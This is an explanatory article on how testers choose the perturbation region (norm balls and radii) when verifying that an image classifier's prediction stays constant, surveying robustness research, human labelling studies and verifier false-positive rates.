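# Choosing the region around an input when testing whether a neural network's prediction stays constant

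## What does it mean to test whether a prediction stays constant around a point?

A neural network is locally robust at an input if its prediction stays the same under every small change to that input that the tester has chosen to consider. A highly accurate network can still lack this property. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made the image classifier Inception v3 mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody can see.

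Testing whether a prediction stays constant requires a network, a starting input, and a region of interest, which is the set of changed inputs for which the prediction must stay the same. Neither the network nor the data specifies this region, so a person has to choose it, and what a pass or a failure means depends on that choice.

### Inputs as lists of numbers

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a label. A greyscale picture becomes a list with one number per pixel, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour picture needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. A neural network classifier passes the list through layers of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions to produce one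 score per class. The class with the highest score is the label, written f(x) for an input x.

A perturbation is a change to that list, written as a second list δ of the same length. The tester adds δ to the original list x to get x′ = x + δ. Sensor noise, a dirty lens and a deliberate attack all change the numbers that reach the network.

To say what "a little" means, the tester needs a measure of the length of δ. Mathematicians call such a measure a norm. Three are in wide use for images:

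- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single number. Brightening a whole photograph by one faint step is a small change under ℓ∞, because no pixel moves far.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Faint grain across a whole photograph can have the same ℓ2 length as one stark dot.
- ℓ0 counts the pixels that differ at all, by however much. One stuck white pixel on a dark coat has an ℓ0 length of 1. (Strictly speaking ℓ0 is not a norm, though papers treat it as one.)

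These measures can disagree badly about the size of a change. Shifting every one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ∞ length of about 0.03, an ℓ0 length of 1,024 (every pixel in the image), and an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white produces a change with an ℓ∞ length of 1, an ℓ0 length of 1, and an ℓ2 length of about 1.73. The two changes are nearly equal under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, the first is tiny and the second is as large as a change can be, while under ℓ0 the order is reversed. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which measure is best, and note that none matches human perception perfectly.

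The 255 in 8/255 comes from how computers store images. Each colour value is usually a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 scales it to between 0 and 1. A limit of 8/255 under ℓ∞ lets each red, green and blue value rise or fall by up to 8 steps, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers by their resistance to attack, uses this limit for CIFAR-10.

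The norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of x. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this ball is a box, because each number in the input can vary within its own interval. If we count only whole steps of 1/255, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image can hold 17 to the power 3,072 different images, a number about 3,780 digits long. That is too many to run the network on one at a time, so researchers either search the ball for failures or try to prove that it contains none.

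### The definition, and the part the tester supplies

Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, the description of a software tool for verifying networks, give the usual definition of local robustness in one line:

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

An x′ inside the ball with f(x′) ≠ f(x) is an adversarial example, whether or not an adversary produced it. The property fails if the ball contains even one such point.

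Some papers replace f(x) in this formula with the true label, the one a competent human judge would give. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), for example, requires the correct class at every point of the ball. A network that calls a dog a cat throughout the ball satisfies the original formula but not the one with the true label. The two versions are equivalent if the tester starts only from inputs that the network classifies correctly.

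The norm ball is the most common choice of region, but the definition allows others. *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy* (Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues, 2023) defines the region as a general neighbourhood I(x) and requires every input in it to receive the same label. I(x) may be an ℓ∞ ball, in which case the definition tests for sensitivity to noise. It may also be the set of records that match a bank customer's record in every entry except a sensitive one, such as gender, which can take any value. The definition then tests for discrimination.

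I(x) is the only part of the definition that the tester has to choose. The network already exists, x comes from a data set, and running the network gives f(x). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that a typical task in this annual competition for verification tools consists of a network, one image, a value of ε and a time limit. The tools read the region from a file that lists the lowest and highest permitted values for each input number, and they do not check whether those bounds are sensible. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) shows part of such a file for a classifier with 792 inputs and ten classes; the whole file runs to a couple of thousand lines.

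### Why test constancy at all?

Researchers would rather test whether a network's predictions are correct, but they test whether predictions stay constant because nobody can write down what counts as correct for every input. Constancy alone doesn't make a network useful, since a pedestrian detector that answers "pedestrian" to every input is perfectly constant.

Formal verification means proving that software meets a written specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can state a component's safety requirements completely, but human categories such as "pedestrian" can be only partly defined by rules and also need examples. By their estimate, only about half of the standard's verification and testing methods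 remain usable without a specification, even when engineers can read and understand the implementation. A training set does not replace a specification, because it is finite and may be unrepresentative, whereas a specification also covers cases nobody has collected.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, similarly argues that if people could write down when a picture shows a dog, they probably would not need a neural network. He also gives two toy networks with the same structure but different weights. One computes the larger of two numbers exactly. The other turns the pair (3, 2) into 3.049 and (4, 9) into 9.026, so it appears to approximate the maximum. A verifier could check how close the approximation is because the maximum of two numbers has an exact definition, but there is no such reference function for "pedestrian".

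The argument is about perception and does not apply to every network. ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, takes five measurements of an approaching aircraft, such as its distance and angle, and outputs one of five advisories. Its engineers could write real requirements for it. Cordeiro and colleagues report one, that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and closing. For perception, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, proposed specifying the whole vehicle instead of the classifier, by requiring the vehicle to keep a minimum distance from any object. That requirement is much easier to write, but it leaves the classifier without one of its own, and they accept that testing the classifier would still call for at least an approximate specification.

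*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2017) gave a clear early statement of the workaround most of the field has adopted. Image classification tasks, they write, "do not have a formal specification in the usual sense"; ideally the network would match the labels a human assigns. They therefore treat human perception as a function, here called h, which nobody can write out but which people can evaluate on any picture by looking at it.

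1. A person has labelled the image x, so h(x) is available.
2. The user specifies a region around x and assumes that h is constant on it, meaning that a human would give every picture in the region the same label.
3. The correct label is then h(x) throughout the region, even for pictures that no person has ever seen.
4. If the network is right at x and constant on the region, it is right everywhere in the region.

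The test takes the label at one point, applies it to the neighbouring points, and checks whether the network's prediction is constant in place of checking whether it is correct. This inference assumes that the correct labelling, h, is also constant around the point, which computation cannot establish. Examples from Huang and colleagues suggest why the assumption seemed safe. A strong network classified slightly altered photographs of automobiles as a bird, a frog, an airplane and a horse, though the photographs still plainly showed automobiles. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that calls the property "pointwise robustness", and they spell out its use as a substitute for the missing specification.

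Repeating the test around many labelled points brings it closer to a specification of the whole classifier. A full specification would cover every input the network will meet in use, but that set usually has no exact mathematical definition. The usual substitute, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, is the union of small regions around the training inputs. Croce and colleagues apply the same idea in a score called robust accuracy, the fraction of data points on which the classifier gives the correct label under every allowed perturbation. The top entry in their CIFAR-10 table, from March 2021, labelled 92.23% of the unaltered images correctly, but its robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was at most 66.56%. This figure is an upper limit because it comes from a search for adversarial examples, which can miss some.

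Verification still centres on this property. Alberti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field "remains primarily centered on robustness properties", explaining that for images and text it is often impractical or impossible to specify what the network should compute. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes local robustness as the specification that most existing verification work considers, before turning to global robustness, which compares the network's outputs on pairs of inputs instead of fixing one labelled point. Verification also covers other properties, though. The 25 benchmarks of the 2025 competition included image classifiers under ℓ∞ perturbations, but also database indexes, power-grid models and flight controllers. The inputs and outputs of these other systems mostly have meanings that an engineer can write requirements about.

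### Four questions about one region

Once the region is fixed, "is the network robust here?" can still mean several things. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ProTIP*, a paper on image generators, sort the formulations in the literature into four, and Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, states them as questions:

- Existence: does the region contain an adversarial example?
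- Distance: how large can the ball grow before it contains one?
- Worst loss: which adversarial example in the region gives the highest loss? (Loss is the error score that training tries to lower; it is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.)
- Share: what proportion of the perturbations are adversarial?

A made-up case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the only perturbation of interest is a uniform brightness shift of between −8 and +8 whole steps, which makes 17 possible images, and the network changes its label only at +7 and +8. An adversarial example exists, and the nearest one is 7 steps away, so the largest safe radius is 6 steps. The loss may well be highest at +8 rather than at the nearest adversarial example.

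Even for a fixed network and boundary, the share depends on how likely each shift is. If all 17 shifts are equally likely, it is 2 in 17, or about 12%. If small shifts are more common, with probabilities proportional to 9 for no shift, 8 for one step in either direction, and so on down to 1 for eight steps, the share drops to 3 in 81, a little under 4%.

Testing for existence, distance or worst loss requires only a boundary. (For distance, the tester fixes the boundary's shape and the test finds its size.) Measuring the share of perturbations that change the prediction also requires a perturbation distribution, which specifies how likely each perturbation is. Zhao uses the complementary quantity, the probability that the prediction stays the same, and calls it probabilistic robustness. His definition keeps the norm ball as the boundary and adds a distribution inside it.

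Zhang and colleagues object that the boundary-only questions reveal little about how robust a network is once someone has found an adversarial example. In the brightness case, a second network that also failed at −7 and −8 would get the same answers on existence and distance but fail on twice as many shifts. An attacker who can choose the shift needs only one failure, so this difference would not matter to them.

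A method can use random sampling and still answer the distance question rather than measure the share. Randomised smoothing, for example, averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an input, but Zhao points out that its purpose is to certify a safe radius.

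## Why is choosing the region the hard part?

Testing whether a prediction stays constant can replace testing whether it is correct only if the true label is the same throughout the region. If the true label changes within the region, a change in the prediction can be correct, and a network that labels the original input correctly and predicts that same label throughout the region must be wrong about at least one other input.

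The ideal region around x is easy to describe. It is the set of all inputs x′ with h(x′) = h(x), where h(x) is the true label of x, as before. For a photograph of a dog, that means every picture a competent judge would call a dog, in any pose and any light. If a network labels the original photograph correctly and its prediction is constant on this region, it labels every picture of a dog correctly. Ten such tests, one per class, would check a CIFAR-10 classifier completely.

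Nobody can specify this region, though. Doing so would require solving the classification task, because deciding whether a picture belongs to the region means deciding whether it shows a dog. People can judge individual pictures, but the region contains far too many for them to check. Testers therefore use a substitute that a formula can describe, usually a norm ball, and the hard part is knowing how closely it matches the region they want.

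### Two ways for a ball to be wrong

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out what happens when the fit is poor. They define ε\*(x) as the length of the smallest perturbation that turns x into an input of another class:

ε\*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : h(x + δ) is a class other than h(x) }.

A ball contains a picture of another class exactly when its ε is at least ε\*(x). Inputs that show no class, such as static, do not count.

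Distances measured by norms don't match human judgement. If they did, a radius just under ε\*(x) would be ideal, because all the pictures of the same class would lie inside it and everything else outside. One of the paper's examples turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, while sliding the same 3 a few pixels sideways changes more pixels and leaves it a 3. Photographs have the same problem. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 change of 19, and random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch plainly visible. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), replaced a tennis ball with a strawberry using an ℓ2 change of 23.2, less than the 24.3 of a nearly invisible change to the same photograph. Tramèr and colleagues expect this in any data set with small objects,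 because covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

Whatever radius the tester picks, then, one of two things goes wrong:

- If ε is below ε\*(x), some pictures with the same true label lie outside the ball. The network may mislabel the 3 that has moved sideways, and the test will not detect it. This is a sensitivity failure, because the prediction changes when it should not.
- If ε is above ε\*(x), the ball contains the 5, and a network passes only by calling that 5 a 3. This is an invariance failure, because the prediction stays the same when it should change. Papers call such an input an invariance-based adversarial example, a term from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018).

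If the ball is too small, the test is incomplete, but the tester can add other tests. Making the ball too large is worse, because a network can then pass only by giving the wrong answer for some of the inputs in it.

Jacobsen and colleagues show how a single defect can produce both failures. Their two classes are points in 500 dimensions, one class at distance 1 from the centre and the other at 1.3. Their classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and still scores nearly 100% on ordinary test points. An attacker can take an outer point and shift some of its length into the ignored coordinates. The point remains on the outer sphere, but the classifier now measures a shorter distance and predicts "inner". An attacker can also take an inner point and add length in the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. The classifier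 measures no change and still predicts "inner", which is now wrong. A constancy test detects the first error but passes the second.

Even a perfect classifier can fail a constancy test. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two definitions that papers often conflate. "Constant in the ball" requires the network to give every input in the ball the true label of the centre, while "exact in the ball" requires it to give every input its own true label. The paper's clearest example is parity, where the input is a string of bits and the label says whether the number of ones is even or odd. Flipping any one bit changes the correct label, so a function that computes parity perfectly fails the constant version at every input when the radius is one bit, even though it passes the exact version by definition.

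Overlap between balls has a similar effect. If two balls share a point, a classifier that is constant on each must give both the same label. If the balls around all the data points overlap in one connected chain, only a constant classifier can pass. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) compares the two definitions when the ball covers the whole input space. The best classifier is then a constant function under the constant version and the true labelling under the exact version.

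The exact version is clearly preferable, but as Gourdeau and colleagues acknowledge, scoring it requires the true labels of inputs outside the data set. The constant version requires only the label at the centre, which the tester already has.

### Would a better distance help?

Tramèr and colleagues prove that replacing the norm with a distance that perfectly matches human judgement is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

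They call a distance aligned with the true labels if, for any input x, every input of the same class is closer to x than every input of a different class. They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a function that gives every input its true label, by showing that each can be used to construct the other (Lemma 4).

1. Suppose someone has an aligned distance. Collect one labelled example of each class. For handwritten digits, that is ten pictures.
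2. Take any new picture q and measure its distance to each of the ten.
3. One of the ten has the same true label as q. By the definition of alignment, it is closer to q than the other nine are.
4. So the label of the nearest example is the true label of q. This procedure, a nearest-neighbour classifier, is never wrong.
5. Conversely, suppose someone has a perfect classifier. Define the distance between two inputs as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not. This distance is aligned.

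The lemma formalizes the circularity, and its proof is sound, but it rules out less than it may seem to. Alignment constrains the distances between all pairs of inputs at once. For example, a photograph of a dog on a beach must be closer to a drawing of a dog asleep than to a photograph of a cat on the same beach. A robustness test uses the distance only near one data point, and it needs only a guarantee that ε is smaller than ε\*(x).

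Such a guarantee isn't enough to classify new inputs. Suppose a tester is confident that changing each colour value in a photograph by one step out of 255 never turns a dog into a cat. That gives a safe region around every labelled photograph, but a new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of these regions, so the tester still can't label it. The nearest-neighbour trick works only because an aligned distance ranks far-away inputs correctly. The lemma therefore doesn't rule out finding a small region that lies inside the ideal one. Using such a region leads to the sensitivity failure, because the test covers only a small fraction of the pictures that share the label.

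"As hard as" also describes an equivalence between perfect solutions, which implies little about approximate ones. Networks already label 99% of ordinary handwritten digits correctly, and step 5 turns any of these networks into a distance that is usually right. But a test built on that distance would compare one network's predictions with another's.

The tester therefore has to judge whether ε is smaller than ε\*(x) without being able to compute ε\*(x), because its definition contains h. Data can help, for instance by providing the class separation, which is the smallest distance between two data points of different classes. But a data set may not contain the 5 that lies 20 pixels from a 3. The safe radius also varies from image to image. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits much easier to turn into each other than others, and warned that setting one radius for all the data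 may be difficult.

### A proof that guaranteed mistakes

Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was then the only vision data set on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large perturbations. The radii in use had grown accordingly, to ε = 0.3 and 0.4 under ℓ∞. At 0.4, every black pixel can rise to a mid grey of 0.4 and every white one can fall to 0.6. (At 0.5, the ball around every image would contain the same flat grey square.)

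They made the altered digits in two ways. For each of 100 test images, a program slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits, picked a close match, and blended the original towards it as far as ε allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as changing the true label if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image chose the same new digit. The program succeeded on 21% of its images at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4, and the researcher succeeded on 26% and 88%. For untouched digits, everyone agreed on the label of 98 out of 100.

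Another research group had published a network with a proof that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, it gives the image's test label everywhere in the ball of radius 0.4 around the image. The network kept the original label on 96 of the 100 automatically altered images, but its labels matched the people's on only 60% of them according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its detailed results. On the hand-made images, its labels matched the people's on 12%.

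Those figures depend little on this particular network. People had relabelled 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so any network that stayed constant over the ball would have matched the human labels on about 63% and 12%. The experiment therefore mainly tests the choice of ball. If the 50 hand-altered digits are typical, 88% of test digits have a picture of another digit within 0.4, and the network is provably constant around 87% of test digits. At least 75% (88 + 87 − 100) must then be in both groups, and the certificate guarantees a mistake within 0.4 of each of those. The proof is mathematically correct, as Tramèr and colleagues stress, but it covers the wrong region.

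The defended networks also did worse than an ordinary one. On the images altered within 0.4 that people had relabelled, a network trained without any defence agreed with the people's labels 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defended network with 60% robust accuracy at the same radius on the usual test, agreed 8% of the time. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate how a network can look so robust with one that first rounds every pixel to pure black or pure white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so rounding removes almost every perturbation below 0.5. But rounding can also make a 1 identical to a picture that people read as a 4, so the network can't tell them apart.

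Tramèr and colleagues use a made-up task to explain why such networks still score well on ordinary test data. The true label is the sign of one number, x₁, which is always +½ or −½. A second number, x₂, is always +1 or −1. In general x₂ is nearly unrelated to the label, but the people who collected the data tidied it, and in the tidied data x₂ has the same sign as the label, for example, 99% of the time. A classifier that reads only x₂ scores 99%, and no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1 can change its answer, so its robust accuracy at ε = 0.99 is also 99%. But changing x₁ by slightly more than ½ is enough to flip its sign, and therefore the true label. Nothing in the tidied data reveals the problem. MNIST seems to contain features like x₂. For example, the number of pixels above half brightness is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, though it can hardly be what makes it an 8.

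The MNIST result is several years old and concerns very large perturbations of very simple pictures. A smaller ball is a reasonable choice of test region, but training networks on one is less safe than it looks. Tramèr and colleagues found that training with ε below 0.1 already made networks worse than an undefended one on the altered digits, even though those digits lay well outside the training radius. Training had made the networks' predictions constant beyond the ball it used. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one.

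A perturbation can also leave the ideal region without reaching another class, by turning a picture into nothing recognisable. The definition of ε\*(x) leaves out this case. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made large changes to CIFAR-10 images that preserved a network's original label. At an ℓ2 length of about 16, when many of the images looked like coloured static, the network still gave the original label every time with almost complete confidence, while a second network that had played no part in making the images recognised only 48.5% of them. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, made no difference. The second network is a stand-in for human viewers, and the only direct human evidence is a pilot with five people. It is also unclear what the right answer would be for an image of static, unless the network has an option to decline.

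### Are the usual small balls safe?

The standard radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which most researchers have assumed is too small to change what a person sees. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a network that reached 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time, and collected the 2,629 attacked test images that it got wrong. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled each image. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, making up 28% of the network's apparent errors and about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had in effect turned the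 pictured object into one of another class.

If people would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be about 90%. A network that scored 100% on this benchmark would then disagree with people on about a tenth of the images. This figure is rough because it relies on only three raters, all from the research team. CIFAR-10 photographs are also tiny, and people misread some of them before any attack, though their accuracy on the attacked versions was 25% lower than on the originals. The estimate of disagreement could also be too low, because the attack was designed to fool the network rather than people and may have missed label-changing images in other balls.

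Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, searched for small perturbations that change what people see in a picture. They used larger photographs, each a list of 150,528 numbers, and limited the perturbations to an ℓ2 size of 30, which is about 20 steps out of 255 per number if spread evenly. Random perturbations within that limit do not disturb human viewers. The researchers used neural networks to design the perturbations, then showed online participants each picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to sort it into one of nine animal categories. Perturbations designed with an ordinary network had little effect, but with those designed using an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers left the original category. Perturbations could also steer people toward a category picked in advance, which they chose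 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. The results changed little for viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, but no participants had unlimited time to study the pictures.

This result helps explain why small balls seemed safe for so long. Early attacks exploited weaknesses in undefended networks that have little to do with human vision, so the altered automobiles still looked like automobiles. An attack on a robust network has to change features that people also use. The more robust the network, the more often a "successful" attack changes what the picture shows. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports an anecdote about a lecture audience that was shown two images altered within 8/255 and given a short list of classes to choose from. The audience mostly agreed with the network, seeing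 a road where the original was a house and a mountain where it was the sea. Two images are weak evidence, but the anecdote is consistent with the larger studies.

The same problem arises with text. Fact-checking systems decide whether evidence supports a claim, and attackers try to change the verdict by rewording the claim. The region here is the set of rewordings that keep the claim's meaning. Nobody can list them all, so testers tend to use similarity and fluency scores instead. *AtomEval* (2026) breaks claims into their component facts and compares them before and after rewording. For most kinds of attack, the raw success rate was much higher than the rate among rewordings that preserved the claim. A fluent sentence that closely resembled the original could still assert something different, and in those cases the new verdict may have been correct. Counting only rewordings that preserved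 the claim also changed which attacks looked strongest.

### How often are a verifier's counterexamples genuine?

The attack studies measured pictures that researchers had made to fool robust networks or people. A tester who uses a verifier has the more practical question of whether a reported failure is real. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) ran αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier that tries either to prove that the prediction stays constant over a ball or to find a counterexample, on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The study tested six networks from the annual verification competition at radii that the competition uses, 0.03 and 0.05 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10.

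The definition lets the human expert give an image more than one label, because some images resemble more than one class. A counterexample x′ is a false positive if the network's new label is among the labels the expert would accept for x′. For example, if the network changes its answer from 0 to 6 on a picture that could pass for a 6, the change the verifier found is not a mistake.

Thousands of counterexamples are too many for an expert to inspect, so the researchers used an ensemble of other networks instead, with nine networks for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. The ensemble accepted any label that about 30% of its members gave. The paper reports false-positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but these figures match only the first network and radius in each set of results. Adding up all the counts gives slightly different rates. The researchers also inspected the counterexamples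 for the first network in each set by eye.

| Who judged, and which counterexamples | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, first network and radius | 48 of 695 (6.9%) | 12 of 615 (1.95%) |
| Ensemble, all networks and radii | 190 of 3,320 (5.7%) | 75 of 2,231 (3.4%) |
| People, first network and radius | 79 of 695 (11.4%) | 35 of 615 (5.7%) |

(The paper gives the manual MNIST rate as 12.86%, but its own counts, and the true-positive rate of 88.63% that it also reports, imply 11.4%.)

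The ensemble was a poor substitute for an expert. On MNIST it missed 44 of the 79 false positives that people found, and on CIFAR-10 it missed 27 of 35. Networks that learned from the same data probably make some of the same mistakes as the tested network, which is how the circularity in Lemma 4 arises in practice. People still judged roughly nine out of ten counterexamples to be genuine mistakes, so at these radii the ball is a useful but imperfect substitute for the ideal region.

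A bad region can cause two kinds of error, and the study counts only the first, where the network changes its label and is right to do so. The second occurs when the verifier proves the prediction constant over a ball that contains a picture of another class, as happened with the certified MNIST network.

Some of the false positives also occur because the test requires a single label for an ambiguous image, whatever the size of the ball. One of the MNIST originals is officially labeled 0 but also looks like a 6, and others could be a 1 or a 7, or a 4 or a 9, before anyone perturbs them. Such an image sits on the border between two classes, so ε\*(x) is close to zero and no useful radius is safe.

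Afzal and colleagues therefore relax the property. The ensemble looks at the original image x and returns a set of acceptable labels E(x), and the network passes if

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) is in E(x).

For the digit that could be a 1 or a 7, the network may output either label anywhere in the ball, and only another label, such as 8, counts as a failure. However, E(x) can be wrong because it comes from a fallible ensemble. If the ensemble wrongly accepts 7 for a clear 1, the verifier will no longer report a change from 1 to 7.

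Leino and Fredrikson (2021) had earlier proposed similar properties in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, motivated by images that contain two subjects, such as a satellite photograph showing both a highway and a pasture. Their relaxed top-K robustness holds if, for some k up to a chosen limit K, the set of the network's k highest-scoring labels stays the same throughout the ball, so highway and pasture may swap places at the top as long as no third class joins them. Their affinity robustness also requires all the labels in the set to belong to a group approved in advance. Afzal and colleagues restrict only the top label but choose the acceptable labels separately for each image, so neither property implies the other.

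Afzal and colleagues argue that standard local robustness can be so conservative that verifiers fail to approve networks experts would trust. Their results on the first MNIST network at ε = 0.03 give this only limited support. The relaxed property reduced the false-positive rate, as judged by people, from 11.4% to 3.2%, but the number of images the verifier could prove safe rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993. The verifier still found counterexamples for 682 images, nearly all of them genuine.

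## How large should the region be?

The radius ε of a norm ball around an input x has a lower and an upper limit. The ball should contain the input changes that will occur in use, so sensor noise, weather and attackers set the lower limit. The true label should stay the same throughout the ball, so ε must stay below ε\*(x), the length of the smallest perturbation that turns x into an input of another class. If the changes that occur are larger than ε\*(x), no radius satisfies both limits, and the engineer needs a better sensor or a region of another shape.

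Researchers choose a radius by copying one from a benchmark, considering which changes people can see, measuring how far apart the classes lie, or using the known error of a sensor. They may also leave the radius ε unspecified and measure how large a perturbation the network withstands. Each method gives evidence about at most one of the two limits.

### Copying the benchmark

Most papers take the radius ε from earlier papers on the same data set. Researchers have picked these values arbitrarily, according to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), a study of another kind of classifier. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, object that fixing ε in advance requires expert knowledge that may not exist yet. The spread of radii used on MNIST supports their objection. They describe 0.012 as a widely used radius,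 and it lets each pixel change by about 3 steps out of 255. The largest radius in the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues was 0.4, or 102 steps.

A shared radius is useful because a ranking such as RobustBench can compare networks only at the same ε, but a radius chosen for one kind of image may not suit another. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) used 4/255 for its main experiments and repeated them at 8/255, the common choice for CIFAR-10. Networks trained at the larger radius did slightly worse on ordinary test images, but the overall trends stayed the same. Repeating an experiment at a second radius is an easy way to check whether a conclusion depends on ε, but it does not establish that either value suits medical images, where a diagnosis may depend on faint detail.

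The decision-tree study proposes a rule to replace the arbitrary choice. The tester attacks a classifier at increasing radii and computes the attack's success rate:

η(ε) = 1 − (accuracy under attack at radius ε) / (accuracy without an attack).

The tester then picks the ε at which η reaches a chosen target. If a classifier is 90% accurate and the target is one half, ε is the radius at which its accuracy falls to 45%. This makes tests on different data sets about equally difficult, which is useful for comparing training methods. But a stronger classifier would get a larger ε, and the rule doesn't consider the true label or the changes that occur in use.

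### What people can see

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual justification for a small radius, that a human observer would not detect the change. This reasoning is sound because an observer who cannot tell x′ from x has no grounds for giving them different labels, so a ball of undetectable changes lies inside the ideal region. The condition is stricter than necessary, though, since people can see a smudge on a photograph of a dog and still label it a dog.

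Visibility is hard to measure because a norm ball contains changes in every direction, and people notice some far more easily than others. The radius therefore has to be based on the most noticeable change in the ball, not a typical one. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, random noise didn't change what viewers saw, but designed perturbations of the same length did. A tester who set the radius by showing people random noise would have accepted a ball containing images that people see as other animals.

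Bartoldson and colleagues found that the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 does not meet the invisibility condition either. A smaller radius would be safer, but it would exclude more of the changes that occur in real camera images. Rain, glare and motion blur are plainly visible, and a network still has to handle them.

### How far apart the classes lie

The data provide a limit on the region's size that doesn't depend on human viewers. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call labelled data r-separated if points of different classes are always at least 2r apart. The limit is the largest such r, which is half the smallest distance between points of different classes.

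Their theorem shows that if the classes are r-separated, some classifier gives the correct label at every data point and keeps it throughout the ball of radius r around that point. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and chooses the closest class. The proof needs only the triangle inequality:

1. Take a data point x of class y and any input x′ within ε of it. The nearest member of class y is at most ε from x′, because x itself is that close.
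2. Any point z of another class is at least 2r from x. Moving from x to x′ can shorten that distance by at most ε, so z is at least 2r − ε from x′.
3. If ε is smaller than r, then 2r − ε is larger than ε. So x′ is closer to class y than to any other class, and the classifier labels it y.

(Yang and colleagues include ε = r. At exactly that radius two balls can touch, and the point they share cannot have both labels, so ε should strictly be a little smaller.)

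For ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls, if ε is larger than half the class separation, the midpoint between the two closest points of different classes lies in both of their balls. A classifier can give that midpoint only one label, so it must fail the test at one or both of the points.

Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether robustness must reduce accuracy, as several earlier papers had argued. They measured ℓ∞ distances in four image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes).

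| Data set | ε in use | Class separation, training images | Half of that separation | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.3685 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

Every radius in use is less than half the smallest distance between training images of different classes, so a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists for the training images in each dataset. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the accuracy that robust networks lose in practice.

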